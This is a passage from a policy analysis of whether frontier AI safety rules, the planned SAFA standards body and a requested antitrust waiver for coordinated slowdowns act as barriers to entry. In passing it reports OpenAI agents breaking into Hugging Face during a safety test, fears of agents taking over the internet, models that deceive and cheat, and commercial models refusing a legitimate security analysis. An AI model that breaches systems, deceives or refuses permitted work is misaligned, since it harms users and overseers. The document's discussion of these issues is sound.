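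SB 53's cap on penalties limits the cost further. The maximum is $1 million per violation, according to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. If complying would cost a company $10 million, it could break the law nine times, pay the maximum penalty each time, and still save money, though it might lose customers who cared about the violations.

### Who is just above the thresholds

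The developers reply that the duties fall on themselves. In October 2025, a week after Sacks's accusation, Anthropic's chief executive pointed out in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025) that SB 53 exempts companies with revenue below $500 million and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of the exemption. Three months earlier, in its *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework*, Anthropic had said that such rules should not apply to start-ups. Amodei added that start-ups are among the company's most important customers, so damaging them would make no sense.

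Kahn reports that in August 2026 Amodei went further and said Anthropic tries to make proposals that slow down frontier companies while "*advantaging* smaller competitors." Kahn largely agrees. He accepts that large restaurant chains comply with regulations more easily than small restaurants do, but notes that San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants.

This reply is convincing as it applies to small companies, including those that build products on other companies' models. It is less convincing for a company that wants to challenge Anthropic directly, because becoming a serious competitor means crossing the thresholds and losing the exemption. Anthropic's head of state policy told WIRED that it was "hard to imagine a startup meeting that threshold," but WIRED thought that a handful of promising start-ups could.

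As the leaders grow, companies just above the fixed $500 million revenue threshold also become smaller by comparison. When Amodei defended SB 53, Anthropic's revenue was running at $7 billion a year, 14 times the threshold. By August 2026 it was running at $65 billion a year, 130 times the threshold.

The threshold could also discourage a company from growing slightly past it. Suppose a developer with $499 million in revenue keeps 20 cents of each extra dollar as profit. If crossing $500 million adds $10 million in compliance costs, the developer needs about $50 million in new revenue to cover them. Few companies in such a fast-growing industry would limit their growth for this reason, but phasing in the duties as revenue grows would remove the disincentive.

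Anthropic's proposal of June 2026 would cover some companies earlier than SB 53 does. For example, it would cover a start-up with no revenue that spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research, which SB 53 exempts from its framework duty. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) had already suggested using a company's total yearly spending on AI as the trigger, instead of the features of a particular model. Such a test would leave more room for a small company that finds a cheap way to train a powerful model, but it would also leave that model unregulated even if it was dangerous.

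### Companies that loosened their own rules

Several companies loosened or sidestepped their voluntary policies, which they would have had reason to keep strict if the policies had worked as barriers to entry. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its central commitment, which was to pause development if it could not meet its own safety thresholds. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said that Anthropic could not make such commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead." Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said it had created great pressure to declare that models lacked dangerous abilities.

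Gallagher, who writes for a group that monitors the companies' promises, gives other examples. In August 2025 Elon Musk's xAI published a rule against deploying any model that lied more than half the time on one test. A week later it released a model that lied 71.9 percent of the time, arguing that the rule did not apply to a coding model. In February 2026 OpenAI released a model without safeguards that its policy seemed to require, and called the policy's wording ambiguous.

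These cases fit the worked example of a code that binds only the companies that adopt it and so helps their competitors. They also give a cautious company a reason to want a law, which would impose the same costs on everyone. Kaplan's complaint about competitors is consistent with concern about safety, but also with a wish to raise rivals' costs. The evidence on cost slightly favors the safety explanation, because Anthropic did not use the law to make its own expensive practices mandatory. Just before SB 53 took effect, it published a separate, much thinner document to satisfy the law and kept its detailed policy voluntary. Competitors can meet their legal duties just as cheaply.

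### Competition from open-weight developers

An effective barrier to entry should increase the leaders' advantage over time. Kahn reports a test that gives a rough idea of how far ahead they are. Researchers had AI models play 70 new text games without telling them the rules or the goal. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 solved all of the easiest games, while models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and various Chinese developers mostly solved 70 to 80 percent. On the hardest games, Opus 5 solved 20 percent and the others less than 5 percent. Chinese developers, many of which let anyone download their models, were therefore roughly level with two of the largest American developers on this test.

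This is weaker evidence than it seems against the claim that safety rules have closed the market. American state laws barely constrain developers in China, so those developers' success is limited evidence about the prospects of a new American company with a few hundred million dollars. The test also measures what models can do, not how many customers they have. Cautious buyers may still prefer a well-known developer, much as websites kept using Google after the EU's privacy law. SB 53 had been in force for less than a year, so its effects on entry may not have appeared yet.

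### Duties that open-weight developers cannot meet

Compliance costs are a weak barrier for companies that can raise billions. A strong barrier would be a duty that no amount of spending can satisfy, such as a duty to control copies of a model that people have downloaded. The developer can't recall those copies, watch how people use them or stop anyone from removing the safeguards, whereas a company that runs its model on its own computers can do all of this.

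California came closest to such a duty in SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. Open-weight developers feared that the requirement would cover copies on other people's computers, but legislators later limited it to copies under the developer's control. CSIS found no shutdown duty in the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York.

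Duties to keep a model's weights secure could have the same effect. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* asks frontier developers to protect their weights against attackers, including well-resourced governments. If a law applied that duty to every model above a certain level of ability, no developer could publish the weights of such a model, because attackers could then download them. Developers of closed models would probably reach that level first, and open-weight developers that caught up later could not publish their models' weights.

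Companies that publish weights have so far dealt with this by distinguishing between models. Meta and NVIDIA have both released open-weight models, but they also have policies that protect weights and allow them to halt development if the risks are too high, so they can publish a less dangerous model and keep a more dangerous one. A law could make the same distinction by requiring tests before release instead of control afterward. In August 2026 Amodei said he wanted rules to "leave room for open-weights models" while addressing their particular risks, but he did not say how.

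Such a restriction would be easier to defend than the comics or film seal, because a model that helps someone build a biological weapon endangers people who never chose to use it, and a warning label would not protect them. But it would also remove some of the closed developers' cheapest competitors. If foreign developers ignored it, it would mainly keep American open-weight models off the market, while people could still download Chinese ones.

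### Restricted release

Developers can also limit access to their own models. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public because of the model's hacking ability, and gave access only to selected organizations so they could secure their software. According to CSIS, the model could reportedly find thousands of vulnerabilities in major operating systems without human help.

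This did not keep any AI developer out of the market. If anything, it left customers for Anthropic's competitors. But it could have hurt companies that compete with the selected organizations. Suppose two firms sell security testing, and only one can use a model that does ten weeks of work in a week. The other may lose its customers even though its staff are just as good, and Anthropic would in effect have decided which firm succeeded, without intending to.

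The exclusive access was brief, which limited any such advantage. On June 9 Anthropic gave everyone access to Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

Such safeguards can also block legitimate work. *When AI Safety Becomes a Competitive Moat* describes a security investigation in which commercial models refused to analyze more than 17,000 real events. An open-weight model, GLM 5.2, finished the job in hours on the company's own computers. This is a single case, but it shows why the two routes to exclusion matter more together. Refusals by closed developers do limited harm while a good open-weight model is available. If a law also kept such models off the market, the closed developers would decide who could use these abilities.

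On June 12, three days after the release of Fable 5, the government issued a temporary export directive that barred non-US citizens from using Mythos or Fable. The directive applied to models from the company that Sacks had accused of using regulation to protect itself. The same month, the White House set up a voluntary system for developers to give the government access to new models before release. By then five large developers (Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI) had agreements for government testing. An entrant without an agreement could still sell its models, unless large buyers began to require one.

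### The bill that Anthropic circulated

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could suspend a model, and it would have to persuade a federal court.

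The bill would also require independent evaluators to examine developers and their models. Developers could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the results. An evaluator that found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to report it to the Commerce Department.

The bill would have been a poor way for Anthropic to raise its rivals' costs. Evaluators could certify themselves, and Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI predicted that they would compete to offer the "least bothersome audits" at the lowest price. Critics of the bill therefore complained that audits would be too cheap, which conflicts with Sacks's charge because it depends on audits being expensive. The rival FRONTIER Act, which a Republican and a Democrat introduced in July, includes standards and licenses for evaluators. These would probably make audits more useful, but also more expensive for a company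 just above the threshold.

The stronger objection is that the bill would override state laws on frontier AI, including SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. The Commerce Department also could not later set standards for evaluators or define what counts as a safe model. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the bill could prevent stronger regulation just as stricter state laws were becoming likely. This resembles the strategy in Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett's model, in which firms offer enough restraint to make a tougher law not worth fighting for. A single national rule would also save entrants from complying with several state laws, so the bill could both weaken public protection and make entry easier.

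An Anthropic spokesperson said the bill represented the framework the company had promoted since June, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). But Anthropic's policy text had called for governments and industry to set standards for evaluators, and the leaked bill contained none. After several days of criticism, the company's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that Anthropic would rewrite it.

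## Frontier AI: the standards body planned by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic

The Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), which Anthropic is planning with Google and OpenAI, could start work without Congress, unlike Anthropic's bill, which has no effect unless Congress passes it. As with the film and comics codes, some of an industry's leading firms would write rules that their competitors might one day have to follow.

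### How a federal plan became a private one

The idea comes from *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, which Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published on July 14, 2026. It urged the United States to create a standards body under federal oversight, modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organization that regulates American brokerage firms. At first, developers of the most capable models would voluntarily submit them up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous abilities such as hacking. Once the tests proved reliable, these models would have to pass them before release in the United States.

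The voluntary stage would have changed little, because the review system the White House set up in June already had a 30-day window and no power to block a release, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). The compulsory stage mattered more to competitors, because a developer that failed the tests would have lost the American market.

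Hassabis wanted the body running before the end of the year, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Microsoft is not one of SAFA's planned founders, but its chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed the idea (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic's Dario Amodei wanted the government to have more power. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compares his plan to the Federal Aviation Administration because a federal agency could block a model's release from the start.

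The White House drafted an order to set up a public-private body, but the plan stalled. The Chinese financial journalist 李 gives the fullest account, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, and blames public opposition from Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports that the order lacked support inside the administration. Both explanations may be right, since Gold (2026), in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*, writes that Zuckerberg reportedly advised President Trump against a standards body. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government acted further.

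OpenAI confirmed on September 15 that it was working with Anthropic and Google. On September 24, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by the end of the year or early in 2027. As of early December, they do not appear to have announced a launch, a charter or any members.

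These events only partly fit the theory that firms write codes to head off a law. The three companies first asked for federal oversight, and Trump, who had called warnings about AI "hoaxes," was hardly threatening to impose it. But a firm that wanted to burden its rivals would also want the government to back its standard, so the request does not establish the companies' motives.

The threat of legislation has since grown. According to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), California's proposals in November included emergency shutdowns and independent monitors for AI developers. If SAFA opens in early 2027, its founders will be able to tell lawmakers that the industry already has its own system.

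### What SAFA would do

SAFA's main tasks would be to support outside testing of models before release, write rules for reporting safety and security incidents, turn developers' existing promises into common standards, and certify independent auditors. Each task could help new entrants as well as burden them.

| Task | How it could help an entrant | How it could burden an entrant |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Buyers might trust one respected result | The first sale comes later |
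| Incident reporting | The entrant learns from other companies' failures | Bad publicity hurts an unknown company more |
| Common standards | The entrant knows what buyers expect | The founders may already meet the requirements |
| Certifying auditors | A cheaper auditor can prove its competence | Fewer auditors qualify, so fees rise |

The third task is closest to a barrier under Stigler's definition, because SAFA's standards might only repeat what the founders' own safety policies already require. But if the standards matched the founders' strictest promises, the founders would have to spend more too, since they have loosened or sidestepped several of them.

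The working group has not decided whether SAFA should test models itself. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already does some of this work, but some members doubt that it has enough resources. In November, Euronews' *US centre for AI safety left leaderless* (2026) reported that CAISI had no head. If CAISI is weak, SAFA would have a good reason to test more, but there would also be fewer independent results to compare with its own.

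The industry already has the Frontier Model Forum, which Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft founded to identify good practices, support research and share information. SAFA's founders want a body with more power to act. A person who had worked with the forum told reporters they doubted another organization would solve much, and that companies and policymakers sometimes create new bodies to answer public concern.

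SAFA's choice of leaders could also affect how it treats competitors. The companies have reportedly approached Sriram Krishnan about becoming chief executive. He advised the White House on AI until June 2026 and was previously a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, according to 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026). Andreessen Horowitz invests in start-ups, so he would be an unlikely person to run a scheme against them, but the companies would also have a reason to pick him if they expected to be accused of one.

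The candidates for science adviser include Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation. Both know the subject well, but each could have a conflict of interest, because METR might need certification from SAFA and SAFA would judge OpenAI's models. In the boiler case, an expert on the subcommittee used his position against his employer's competitor. The working group had not contacted everyone on its list of candidates, so these appointments may not happen.

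### Who would count as a frontier developer

SAFA would write the tests that decide which models need evaluation. Hassabis suggested using scores on a set of benchmarks, which the body would update as AI improved. The state laws instead use computing power and revenue, and the founders cannot change those criteria. Under SAFA, the founders might be able to decide which of their competitors had to comply.

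Whether smaller developers would have to comply depends heavily on how often the body raised its threshold. Suppose models must be evaluated if they score at least 70 on a capability test. The leaders score 80, a smaller rival scores 65, and everyone gains 5 points every three months. With a fixed threshold, the rival has to comply after three months. If the threshold also rises by 5 points every three months, the rival stays exempt unless it starts catching up. A year later, it could release a model that scored 85 without evaluation, even though the leaders must submit models that score 80 today.

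A rising threshold would therefore be easier on entrants but worse for safety. Hassabis's plan would exempt all models below the threshold, including those from start-ups and universities. It would cover any model above it, wherever the model came from and whether or not the public could download it.

For models above the bar, waiting for a review would probably cost entrants the most. An established developer can keep selling its current model while SAFA reviews the next one. A new company that spends $40 million a month and has nothing else to sell would lose about $40 million during a 30-day wait, four times the $10 million assumed earlier for a full year of compliance. The loss would be smaller if the review ran alongside the company's own final tests or took less than the 30-day maximum Hassabis proposed.

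Some possible tests could also favor one way of building a model. Hassabis wants evaluators to check that models produce reasoning people can read. That would help evaluators notice deception, but a developer whose model reasoned in another form might fail even if it could show by other means that the model was safe. An entrant is more likely than an incumbent to depend on an unusual design. The makers of plastic conduit had a similar problem with an electrical code written with steel in mind.

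Open-weight developers could not meet a duty to fix serious flaws in copies that people had already downloaded. SAFA could address this by testing open models more thoroughly before release. It would need people who understand open models to design those tests, and Hassabis's proposal included board seats for them. The founders have not announced whether SAFA's board will include those seats.

### The dispute over who writes the rules

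On September 13 Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He agreed that AI needs guardrails but wrote that the dispute was over "who writes them, who gets to participate and whose interests the rules are protecting," according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

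Cohere competes with all three founders, so Gomez has an interest in the answer. His description also goes further than the known plan. Cartels usually restrict output or fix prices, and SAFA's four tasks would do neither. However, Hassabis did suggest that his proposed body could coordinate a slowdown in development, which would be closer to restricting output and raises its own antitrust questions.

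Other critics worry that SAFA could create a new requirement for entering the market that some competitors, especially open-weight developers, had no part in drafting. This effect is still hypothetical, since nobody has published a standard yet.

The founders can reply that SAFA would start with their own models. Its first round of evaluations is not expected to include Meta or most open-weight developers. A code that binds only its authors usually helps their competitors, as the two-firm example showed. If the founders wanted to slow open-weight developers, they would have little reason to leave them out at first.

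The same exemption would leave those developers out while the founders wrote the first tests. Companies would learn which tests worked on models that run on the founders' own computers, and SAFA could later apply those tests to any open model that no longer qualified for the exemption. Some Chinese open-weight developers are already close to American companies on certain benchmarks, so the exemption might not last long. The founders could easily address this concern by letting outsiders vote on the standards before having to follow them.

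The founders also have a reason to act together that is unrelated to excluding competitors. Hassabis described developers as locked in an intense race in which progress outpaces their understanding. A company that delays a dangerous model on its own may lose customers to one that does not. Anthropic made the same complaint when it dropped its promise to pause. There was also a recent failure for the plan to address. During a safety test, a group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

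The timing supports the founders a little, because SAFA does not seem to have been a hurried response to the public alarm in September. According to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*, their talks began before Amodei publicly called for coordination on September 12. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, traces the talks to Hassabis's July essay.

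Bill Gates said that self-regulation was not enough for AI, which is nearly the opposite of Gomez's criticism. Both could turn out to be right at different times. A body that cannot enforce its rules does little for safety and little harm to competitors, but giving it more power to protect the public would also give it more power to exclude them.

### Zuckerberg, Huang and the rival plans

Zuckerberg and Huang opposed the government-backed version, but neither seems to object to every kind of audit. On September 29 Meta and Nvidia joined OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI in signing a White House accord. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as a one-page voluntary pact that calls for "four layers of controls and auditing," including outside evaluators and independent board oversight. Zuckerberg spoke there of the need for public confidence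 in the technology, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

Huang had said two weeks earlier that predictions of AI destroying humanity were "not grounded on science." At the White House he said that "safety is how trust is earned." The two statements are compatible, because someone can doubt that AI will destroy humanity and still want it tested for ordinary failures. The accord also let each company choose its own auditor, whereas SAFA would give three of their competitors a say in which auditors were acceptable.

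Both men had commercial reasons to prefer this. Meta competes with SAFA's founders and has released open-weight models. Nvidia sells chips to nearly every large developer, so it gains when there are more of them and when they build faster.

Nvidia also backs a group of its own, the Open Secure AI Alliance. By August 4, three weeks after Hassabis published his essay, the alliance had more than 120 members and had proposed guidelines called SAFE, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026). A group that large should be able to claim to represent the industry more easily than three companies can. But its size does not show how much influence the smaller members have, especially if many of them depend on Nvidia's chips.

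The alliance could limit SAFA's power if buyers accepted either group's standards. A developer that found SAFA's rules unfair could then follow the alliance's instead, which would give SAFA a reason to keep its requirements reasonable. But buyers might demand both, and a small developer would then have to pay to comply twice. Competition between standards could also weaken safety, because developers might choose the easier set.

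The federal government has started doing some of what SAFA planned. In October its AI task force began work and told developers to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). In early December the accord's six signatories agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31 and to have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls by January 31, 2027. These promises are still voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

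Because of the December deadline, SAFA's founders will probably have hired auditors before SAFA decides what makes an auditor qualified. If SAFA then approved only firms like the ones its founders had chosen, competitors that had hired other auditors would have to switch. A standard set in good faith might have the same result if the founders had hired the best firms, so SAFA would need to publish its reasons.

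### Who could make SAFA's approval necessary

The companies have not explained how SAFA would enforce its standards or whether developers would have to join. For now, a developer could ignore SAFA and keep selling. That would change if a gatekeeper began to demand SAFA's approval, which none can do yet but several could later.

Cloud providers could do the most direct damage. Many businesses use AI models through the cloud services of Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which also rent smaller developers the computers they need. Google would help write the standard and also controls a route to customers, much like the film studios that enforced the seal through their own theaters. Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft in OpenAI, so all three have a stake in the success of at least one of the body's founding companies.

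If Google alone refused to host uncertified models, their developers could move to Amazon or Microsoft. If all three refused, a start-up would have to find a smaller provider or build its own data centers. But the providers would lose revenue from every model they turned away, and agreeing with each other to refuse would carry a serious legal risk. The Supreme Court let the heater company Radiant Burners sue over a similar refusal by gas utilities.

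Nvidia would be even harder to replace than a cloud provider because nearly every large developer uses its chips. It might have been SAFA's most powerful enforcer, so its opposition protects entrants.

Insurers would be more likely to raise a rival's costs than to exclude it. Suppose a hospital can buy a leading developer's model for $1.2 million a year or an entrant's for $1 million. If its insurer charges an extra $300,000 because the entrant's model lacks certification, the entrant's model costs the hospital $1.3 million in total, and the entrant has to cut its price by more than $100,000 to win the contract. The surcharge would be fair if uncertified models caused more claims, but insurers have little experience of severe AI accidents and might rely on the certificate instead.

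Large customers could have the same effect without a formal rule. A bank might require certification to be safe, much as website owners kept using Google when the EU's privacy law took effect.

Government buyers have more power than any single company. If federal agencies bought only models that SAFA-approved auditors had examined, many contractors would probably adopt the same rule. A state could also write SAFA's standards into law, as most states did with the electrical code. A developer that lost sales because of such a law would have trouble recovering damages under antitrust law.

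Courts could give developers a reason to follow the standards even if no buyer required them. American courts usually accept an industry's standards as evidence of reasonable care, though not as conclusive proof. If someone used a model to commit a crime, a victim's lawyer could ask why its developer had skipped tests that its competitors ran. A large developer can afford to argue that its own tests were better. A small one might follow SAFA's standards just to avoid that argument, and it couldn't claim a boycott because no one would have refused to deal with it.

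Customers and insurers seem most likely to act first, because they could add a question about certification to forms they already use. Their demands would mostly raise developers' costs. Keeping a developer out altogether would take a law or a joint refusal by the cloud providers, and even then open-weight models would be hard to exclude, because businesses can run them on their own computers.

### What FINRA has that SAFA lacks

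FINRA is a private regulator with strong powers backed by federal law, which requires nearly every firm that trades securities for the public to join. Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) explains that FINRA writes and enforces rules for brokerage firms, licenses the people who work there and resolves disputes, and that its members' fees fund it. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, oversees FINRA and reviews its rules.

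SAFA's founders have borrowed the idea of an industry regulator without either of these features. The lack of supervision matters less while membership is voluntary, because an unhappy developer can leave. But if gatekeepers made SAFA's approval necessary and the government still did not supervise it, SAFA would have some of FINRA's power over newcomers, who would have no SEC to hear their complaints. They could sue under antitrust law, but Carlon, a maker of plastic conduit, won in the Supreme Court seven years after filing its suit.

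FINRA also has far more members than SAFA could expect to have, and it reserves board seats for small firms. By its own counts, it had about 5,000 member firms at the end of 2007, the year it was created, and about 3,300 at the end of 2023. About nine in ten are small, with 150 or fewer registered brokers, so small firms must account for most of the decline.

Compliance costs probably contributed, but the 2008 financial crisis also closed some firms and pushed others into mergers, and online trading drove commissions down. Many brokers also became investment advisers, whom FINRA does not regulate. Some may have switched to escape its rules, and others because clients preferred an annual fee for advice. The totals cannot show how much each cause mattered, and they leave out firms that never opened.

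There are too few frontier developers for a similar count to show much about SAFA's effect on entry. Comparing how long its reviews take would be more useful. If SAFA took ten days to clear a founder's model and thirty to clear a comparable model from a newcomer, the newcomer would lose twenty more days of sales than the founder, even though both had taken the same tests. SAFA could make that comparison possible by publishing each review's start and end dates, along with its reasons for every refusal.

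## Frontier AI: the request to slow development together without antitrust liability

None of SAFA's four planned tasks would slow AI development. An agreement to slow development carries a greater legal risk than a shared safety standard, and developers have asked the government for protection from that risk. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published on September 12, proposed three steps. First, each frontier developer would let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's, which Anthropic promised to do at once. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress." Third, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

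Amodei wrote that parts of the second step were legally difficult and would need government support. Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) quotes the request, under which the government would have to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" but would not have to join the companies' discussions.

The idea and the effort in Congress both predate the essay. In June the Anthropic Institute raised the possibility of a coordinated, verified pause, and Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warned that antitrust law might prevent one. The effort in Congress involved Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat. According to Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, senators had secured a narrow exemption for AI companies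 in the annual defense policy bill earlier in the year. Congress treats that bill as must-pass, so a provision inside it does not need its own vote. By mid-September, Congress had not enacted an exemption.

Accounts differ on how broad a waiver the companies want. Amodei called it narrow, while Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes a "broad exemption" that would let AI companies pursue a coordinated slowdown.

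### Sharing warnings and agreeing to slow down

If a developer discovers that criminals have found a way around its safeguards and tells its competitors, they can fix their own models. The companies still compete on price, quality and speed, so customers lose nothing. The Justice Department and the FTC said in a 2014 joint policy statement that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns.

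Suppose the developer offers to hold back its next model until March if the others hold back theirs. Customers wait longer for a better product, and no developer has to worry that a competitor will release one first. This is close to an output restriction, except that the companies limit how fast their products improve instead of how much they sell. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the largest American carmakers over an alleged agreement to delay pollution controls, and the carmakers settled without a trial. They were accused of delaying a technology that protected the public, whereas AI developers would be delaying one they consider dangerous, but in both cases the agreement would be among competitors not to outdo each other.

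Many real conversations would fall between these two. A developer that warns its competitors about a dangerous ability in an unreleased model also tells them how far along the model is. If it adds that fixing the problem will take three months, they learn how long they have before the model can take their customers. A waiver for "safety conversations" could therefore help companies coordinate their releases even if it didn't mention release dates. A waiver that covered only warnings about attacks would be much safer, but it would not permit the limits on progress that Amodei proposed.

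### The case for slowing down together

Amodei gave two reasons for acting now. The first was that AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors, so AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. The second was that OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of more capable agents could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He considered a slowdown pointless in 2023, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers of later ones. Current models can deceive and cheat, so researchers could use an extra year or two to study how to prevent this behavior.

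A developer that slows down alone bears most of the cost and may not make anyone much safer. Suppose two developers compete for profits of 100, and an accident involving either developer's AI would cost each of them 100.

| What the developers do | Chance of an accident | Expected result for each |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | 20% | 50 − 20 = 30 |
| One races, one slows down | 15% | Racer: 80 − 15 = 65; other: 20 − 15 = 5 |
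| Both slow down | 5% | 50 − 5 = 45 |

Each developer earns more by racing, whatever its competitor does, so both race and expect 30, although both would expect 45 if they could trust each other to slow down. Neither company takes into account the additional losses an accident would impose on the public. In most markets customers can avoid a careless company by buying elsewhere, but changing suppliers would not protect anyone from a widespread AI accident.

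The argument for an exemption depends on how much the developers have to lose. If each would lose 400 in an accident instead of 100, a developer would expect a payoff of 30 if both slowed down but only 20 if it raced alone. It would be willing to slow down as long as it could see that its competitor was doing the same. Independent evaluators inside both companies might provide enough proof, and each company could decide on its own to slow down, which antitrust law allows. An agreement is needed most when the companies' own losses would be small compared with the public's.

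The case for letting the companies slow development together is stronger while the government refuses to act. President Trump rejected the calls for regulation, and if the danger is 6 to 12 months away, a law that passes in two years would come too late.

Even so, an agreement might not slow the most dangerous work, because the developers would save the most money by cutting back whatever work is most expensive. They would also set the pace based on their own profits and losses, while a regulator could consider the public's losses too. This is the usual reason for controlling pollution by law instead of letting factories agree among themselves on how much to produce.

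### Opposition in Washington and outside it

On September 15, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that companies seeking both regulation and an antitrust exemption set off "all of my alarm bells." He accused them of seeking "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge" (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Ferguson was giving his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. Law360 later reported that the Trump administration had dismissed the request as "moat-digging," business slang for building protection against competitors.

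Ferguson's objection depends on combining an antitrust exemption with regulation. An exemption alone would let companies cooperate without giving them any power over outsiders, and regulation alone would leave them competing with each other. Anthropic had asked for both. In June, Amodei had called for mandatory testing for risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted at the time that people would accuse the company of trying to lock in its dominance.

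The White House had encouraged Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on safety standards among themselves, so the administration's position is less consistent than the term "moat-digging" suggests.

*Smackdown for AI companies seeking 'antitrust exemption'* (Mark, 2026) reports that two Senate Republicans also came out against exemptions on September 15. Banks is a Republican too, so the party was divided over the idea. Criticism came from outside the right as well. In the Washington Monthly, Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request for an exemption "a ruse," but they did not oppose safety talks themselves and set out a way to structure them in the meantime.

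Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial competition could make AI more dangerous, but objected to letting the industry police itself, especially when the leading company suggests it. Anthropic was profitable, ahead of OpenAI and preparing to go public. A company in that position has more to gain than its competitors from a rule that keeps everyone in the same order. Aidan Gomez of Cohere, which is well behind the leaders, made his "cartel" accusation the day after Amodei's essay appeared.

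Karpf's point about motive can be argued either way, because the leader also gives up the most if it slows down and others do not. Whether Anthropic would gain depends on which companies have to obey the limits.

### The lawsuit

On September 18, six days after the essay, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI in the federal district court that covers San Francisco. Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Collusion?* identifies them as Cheyenne Hunt, a lawyer; Charles Buist and Nick Spetsas, both Florida attorneys; and Christine Bullock, a California resident. They want to represent everyone in the country who pays for ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Grok.

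The plaintiffs in *Buist v. Anthropic PBC* allege an agreement to slow the improvement of competing products, in violation of section 1 of the Sherman Act. They want a jury trial, a court order against the agreement and triple damages. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, notes that the complaint relies on executives' public statements and press reports, with no internal documents or confidential witnesses. It says the companies "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public" their agreement.

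The plaintiffs say that Amodei's essay was the proposal and that Musk, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis accepted it by posting approving responses the same day. Two days later Altman said that OpenAI did not think it had to wait for an antitrust exemption or a law. The next day OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs argue that Amodei's request for a waiver proves the companies knew the law was a problem, and that going ahead without one proves intent.

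According to the writer Amee Vanderpool, the complaint also cites an earlier statement, from July, in which senior employees of several developers acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" their work. That statement called on governments to back a global effort, so it supports the companies' account of the problem at least as well as it supports the claim of a conspiracy.

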